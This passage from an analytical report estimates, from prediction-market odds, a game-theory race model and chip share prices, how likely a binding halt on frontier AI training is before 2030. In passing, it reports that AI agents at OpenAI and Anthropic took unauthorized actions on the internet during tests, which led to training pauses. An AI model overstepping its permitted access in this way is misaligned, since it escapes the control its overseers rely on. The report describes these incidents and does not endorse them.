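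There is much less evidence for the other two platforms. The Asterisk essay says Metaculus has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts, meaning that events given a 10% chance happened about 10% of the time. But it gives no figures, and its author used to be the site's chief technology officer. Manifold cites a user's chart that compares prices halfway through each market's life with the outcomes. The prices appear to match the outcomes well overall, but those under 10% may be less accurate. Both sites publish calibration charts, and the lowest-probability group on each is the one to check.

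None of the three studies reports AI policy as a separate category. The Asterisk essay counts only dozens of AI markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, and judges them "too low-quality to be useful" to anyone making a decision. Many are bets on which company will have the best model in a given week, and their odds give no information about a halt.

It will take a long time to find out how accurate low odds on AI policy are. If forecasters give 40 separate policy questions a 5% chance each and are exactly right, there is still a 13% chance that all 40 resolve No. A 95% chance of at least one Yes would require 59 such questions.

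## How to combine the odds into one estimate

Suppose someone planning a data center wants to know, on 3 December 2026, how likely a binding halt on frontier training is before 2030. No known market covers exactly that event, so she has to estimate the probability from market prices for other events. Her deadline is 1,125 days (3.08 years) away.

### Choosing the event

She counts a halt if the US government, alone or with other countries, bans training runs above a stated size. The limit must be below the largest run any company has already completed in the United States. The ban must take effect before 2030 and last at least 180 days.

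This estimate covers a level 4 ban in the United States and any level 5 agreement the country joins. Treating them as one event is safer than adding their odds. A treaty with China would normally need an American law or order to implement it, so adding the odds of a treaty to those of a law would count the same halt twice.

A bill already in Congress would meet the definition. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a proposal by Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department sets safety rules. The House version applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems. The threshold is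 a thousandth of the one in the 2023 workshop's treaty story and well below recent frontier training runs. The bill therefore matches level 4 more closely than the draft Anthropic pitched in October, which would only let officials block models.

### Converting the forecasts

The next step is to turn each forecast into a hazard rate. The last column shows the probability of a halt if that rate held from 3 December 2026 to the end of 2029.

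| Question | Odds and date | Size | Deadline | Hazard per year | Implied chance before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International moratorium (Manifold) | 23%, 25 March 2026 | 9 traders | End of 2033 | 3.4% | 10% |
| US limits on computing capacity (2023 workshop) | 15%, spring 2023 | 5 or 6 people | 2027 | 4.5% | 13% |
| US–China treaty that controls or monitors AI (Metaculus) | 19%, July 2025 | Not given | 2030 | 4.7% | 13% |
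| US–China agreement on frontier research (Manifold) | 6%, 10 March 2026 | 10 traders | End of 2026 | 7.6% | 21% |
| US AI safety law (Polymarket) | 9%, 3 June 2026 | $99,437 | End of 2026 | 16% | 39% |
| A company pauses any research or training (Kalshi) | 10%, 3 June 2026 | $5,019 or $27,258 | End of 2026 | 18% | 43% |
| The same, five days later (Kalshi) | 13%, 8 June 2026 | The same | End of 2026 | 25% | 53% |
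| Anthropic pauses training (Polymarket) | 40%, 10 October 2026 | Not given | 31 October 2026 | 890% | Over 99.9% |

Averaging the last column would give more than a third, but it would combine the odds of a treaty with the odds of a paused experiment. A single reading is also fragile, as Kalshi's two rows show. ClearMarket's 10% and Solflare's 13% are three points apart, but the gap grows to ten points when both are carried forward to 2030.

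Manifold's moratorium question is the best starting point because it requires a binding restriction and has the most distant deadline, so its price depends less on the news in any particular month. But it has only nine traders, so the 23% needs substantial adjustment.

### Why a constant rate fails

OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a qualifying pause within three months of the 10% reading, whereas at a steady 18% a year such pauses would come about five and a half years apart on average. Nolan reports that Anthropic acted after its AI agents took unauthorized actions on the internet during tests, much as OpenAI's had. Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its safeguards. The two companies had similar trouble with similar agents, so the risk of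 a pause rose at both together.

Assuming a constant rate can produce a wrong forecast even from an accurate market price. Suppose traders in June saw an 80% chance that the companies' safeguards were sound and nobody would ever pause, and a 20% chance that the safeguards were failing, in which case a pause by the end of the year had a 50% chance. The price would be 10%, the same as with a steady hazard of 18%. But the chance of a pause before 2030 would be at most 20%, while the steady hazard gives 43%.

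Extrapolating from a short-term market can also mislead when the risk of a halt comes in bursts. Suppose a serious AI alarm occurs every two years on average and lasts two months, with a 10% chance of leading to a binding halt, and that no halt can happen at other times. The long-run hazard is then 5% a year, which gives a 14% chance of a halt before 2030. Someone who sees odds of 10% on a two-month market on the first day of an alarm, and treats that risk as constant, would calculate a hazard of 63% a year and an 86% chance of a halt before 2030.

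The estimate should count the burst of risk from the current alarm only once. The chance of getting through the alarm without a halt is 90%, and the chance of getting through the rest of the period without one, at a risk of 5% a year, is about 86%. Multiplying these gives a 78% chance of no halt, so the chance of a halt is 22%.

Polymarket's 40% in October can't be carried forward to 2030 either. At most, it is evidence that October 2026 was an alarming month.

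### Checking that the odds fit together

If every way for one event to happen is also a way for a second event to happen, the first can't be more likely than the second by the same date. In autumn 2024, the odds on Manifold of a company pausing all its largest runs were 12%, with 14 months left. The later odds on Kalshi of a company pausing anything were 10%, with seven months left. The narrower event had the higher odds but the lower hazard, at 11% a year compared with 18%, which is consistent with the rule. Because the readings come from different years, they can't strictly confirm or break it.

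The data-center planner can apply two limits to her own estimate:

- If the 23% for a moratorium by the end of 2033 is right, the same moratorium can't have more than a 23% chance before 2030.
- Metaculus' 19% is a ceiling for a halt by US–China treaty, unless she thinks the forecast is out of date. It doesn't limit her total, because the United States could also act without China.

Comparing prices on two different questions can also show what kind of pause traders expect. On the day Polymarket advertised the 40% chance that Anthropic would pause in October, it gave a 6% chance that the AI bubble would burst by the end of the year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). Let x be the chance of a burst if Anthropic paused in October. Then 0.40 × x can't exceed 0.06, so x is at most 15%. Traders apparently thought a pause at Anthropic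 was unlikely to crash AI companies' shares, which suggests they were betting on a short or partial one. This is only a rough reading, because 24/7 Wall St. doesn't define a burst.

### From 23% to 7%

The planner now has four adjustments to make to the Manifold price.

The first corrects for overpricing. Le's correction, described with the other biases, turns 23% into 15% with b at 1.45, the average for political contracts on Polymarket. Nobody has measured b for halt questions on Manifold, so using a cash market's value is an assumption. Le measured the total error in prices, so also subtracting something for thin trading or for money tied up until the deadline would count those errors twice. The unrounded figure, 14.8%, corresponds to a total hazard of −ln(1 − 0.148), or 0.160, over the whole life of the question.

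She then has to decide how much of the 0.160 falls within her window. If the hazard is constant, the share is 3.08 years out of 7.78, or 40%. But Trump opposes binding rules on AI and leaves office on 20 January 2029. Suppose the hazard doubles on that day, so each later year counts as two. The full period then has 2.83 + 2 × 4.95 = 12.73 units of risk, and her window has 2.13 + 2 × 0.95 = 4.03. Her window's share falls to 32%, so the hazard within it is about 0.051.

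The 23% also dates from March, before the break-ins, the company pauses and the midterm elections, so she multiplies the hazard by 1.5, which is a judgment. The 2023 workshop's forecasts of limits on computing power, with and without a moderate catastrophe, imply that such a catastrophe would roughly triple the hazard, so three serves as an upper guide for the multiplier.

The last adjustment is for the difference in definitions. A moratorium could meet Manifold's definition even if it only limited training runs larger than current ones, or ended within a week. Manifold's preamble also mentions a ban on "training or deploying" frontier systems, so a ban on releases alone might count. Suppose half of the moratoriums that meet Manifold's definition would also meet hers. She also counts a ban by the United States alone or with only China, which Manifold generally doesn't. If those bans are as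 likely as the moratoriums that meet both definitions, the two changes cancel out and the multiplier is 1.

The total hazard is 0.160 × 0.317 × 1.5 × 1 = 0.076, and the chance of a halt is 1 − e^(−0.076), or 7%.

The table changes one choice at a time and leaves the others at their middle setting.

| Choice | Low setting | Middle setting | High setting | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price after correction | 11% (b = 1.73) | 15% (b = 1.45) | 23% (no correction) | 5% to 12% |
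| Hazard from January 2029 | Triples | Doubles | Stays the same | 7% to 9% |
| News since March 2026 | × 1 | × 1.5 | × 3 | 5% to 14% |
| Definition | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 2 | 4% to 14% |

The definition of a halt and the news affect the estimate most. The date when Trump leaves office has little effect, because less than a year of the window remains after it.

Setting all four choices low gives 1.6%, and setting them all high gives 46%. But errors in unrelated choices are unlikely to all point the same way, so she can instead divide each setting by its middle value, take the logarithm of each ratio, and then take the square root of the sum of their squares. Doing this separately for the low and high settings gives a range of 3% to 21%.

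The Metaculus treaty forecast can be used to check the Manifold estimate. If a quarter of the treaties it covers would stop training, and an American ban without China is as likely as one with it, the hazard is 4.7% × 0.25 × 2, or about 2.4% a year. Manifold's corrected hazard is 2.1%, so averaging the two would barely change the result. But the quarter is a guess, and if only one treaty in ten would stop training, the Metaculus hazard falls to 0.9%. Some of the same people may also forecast on both sites, which would make agreement between them weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts.

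### Arguments for a higher number

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that a state may want a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. Many people assume instead that no state would stop first, because its rival would win the race.

In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI, which costs both states C. A state prefers to pause, provided its rival also pauses, when

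C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))q / (1 − s) − 1.

Here q is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and s is 0.85, the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe. B is the boost from racing, equal to (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about the technology. Pausing while the rival races takes a higher cost:

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)q / (1 − s) − 1.

If the United States and China are evenly matched, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1, the thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race if the harm from losing control would be less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to pause if it can trust the other to do the same, so diplomacy and inspections matter most in that range. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2, because neither side can be confident of winning a race.

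A clear lead makes agreement harder in one respect. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice, it will pause once C exceeds about 1.4, even if its rival is racing. The rival will keep racing against a paused leader until C reaches 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the rival tries to catch up.

The model shows when a moratorium would be rational, but not how likely one is. Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, citing expert statements, polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. A more recent survey, reported in Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue*, seems to support them. The 272 experts surveyed gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe before 2030, but a loss of $100 billion was enough to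 count as a catastrophe. That loss is small compared with the value of winning a race to superintelligence, so the survey doesn't show that C has passed any of the thresholds.

The preprint, which has not been peer-reviewed, also treats each country as a single actor that chooses once. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that elections can push leaders toward short-term choices, and that self-interest may not be enough without a way to verify a deal. Two of the seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. Their argument is a good reason not to put the odds near zero, but it doesn't justify raising the planner's 7%, because she has already allowed for growing concern by multiplying the hazard by 1.5.

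### Arguments for a lower number

In Faster, Please!, Pethokoukis gives two reasons for doubting a government slowdown besides politics and competition with China. He has followed attempts to regulate social media, and he expects the economic gains from AI to discourage governments from delaying it. Social media is a fair example of how little Congress may do, even about a technology that worries many voters. The economic argument is probably stronger, because the potential gains grow as AI improves. But the potential harm from losing control could also grow, and might offset the gains.

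The game-theory model already includes his point about China, since close competition and a large winner's advantage make states race in it. Polarization and the weaknesses he sees in the Trump administration may not last until 2030, so they are stronger reasons for a low hazard before January 2029 than after it.

The Sanders–Casar bill shows that ordinary legislation adds little to the odds of a halt for now. Cappelletti wrote in September that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and The Standard reports that both versions went to committees. The administration has also issued an executive order that rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

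If that Congress has a 5% chance of passing such a bill, and the bill then has a 20% chance of getting past Trump, this route adds only one percentage point to the estimate. Most of the 7% has to come from a crisis that changes his mind, a deal with China, or the first year of a new presidency. Trump could plausibly change his mind. Semafor reported that he floated further controls on AI development after the July break-in, although by late September he was promising never to stifle the industry.

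These objections fit an estimate in the lower half of the range. Someone who finds them convincing could leave out the multiplier of 1.5 and use 5%.

### Share prices as a cross-check

A halt would hurt the companies that sell chips for AI training, so their share prices should fall when investors think one has become more likely. If the fall reflects nothing else,

rise in probability ≈ fall in the share price / loss expected in a halt.

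After Amodei's September essay, the Philadelphia index of chip companies fell by more than 4%, according to ynet. To convert that fall into a rise in the probability of a halt, we need to know how much chip shares would lose in an actual halt, which has to come from a model. In one private investor's model, an international agency severely limits AI development for two years from the start of 2028, spending on training falls by 90%, and chip shares immediately lose 56% of their value. Dividing 4 by 56 gives a rise of about 7 percentage points in the implied probability of a halt. The price before the essay already allowed for some probability of a halt, p, so the exact formula multiplies this result by 1 − p. If p was 7%, the rise is 6.6 points.

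If that were right, the essay alone would have accounted for nearly all of the planner's 7%. But the loss depends heavily on the model's assumptions about how much of the economy relies on AI and how much of AI's value requires new training. Varying these two assumptions changes the estimated fall in the S&P 500 from 19% to 36%. If the loss on chip shares varied in the same proportion, it would range from 38% to 73%, and the rise in probability would be between about 5 and 11 points.

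The larger problem is that investors were probably reacting to the prospect of a voluntary slowdown as well as a legal ban. Suppose the news raised the odds of a voluntary slowdown by 20 percentage points, and that slowdown would cost chip makers 15% of their value. That explains a fall of 0.20 × 15%, or 3%. Only 1 percentage point of the fall is left to attribute to a binding halt, whose odds would then have risen by less than 2 points. Share prices also reflect the risk of a halt in the 2030s, which is outside the planner's window.

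The fall had other possible causes. ynet notes that Altman had joined Amodei in calling for a slower pace, and that an alignment researcher at Anthropic had put the risk of AI killing everyone above 10%. The analyst Dan Ives dismissed the alarm as "noise" that would not change about $5 trillion of expected AI investment. Companies could train fewer new models and still need many chips to run existing ones.

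Anthropic's own shares show how badly the method can fail. They rose 8% to $99 after the company announced its pretraining delay, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, which cites the Financial Times. In the investor's model, AI laboratories lose 69% in a halt, so the formula implies that the delay cut the odds of a halt by about 11 percentage points. Subtracting that from the original 7% would leave a probability below zero. A more likely explanation for the rise is that Anthropic lost little immediate business, since its current models stayed on sale, as reported in Rojas (2026), *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.
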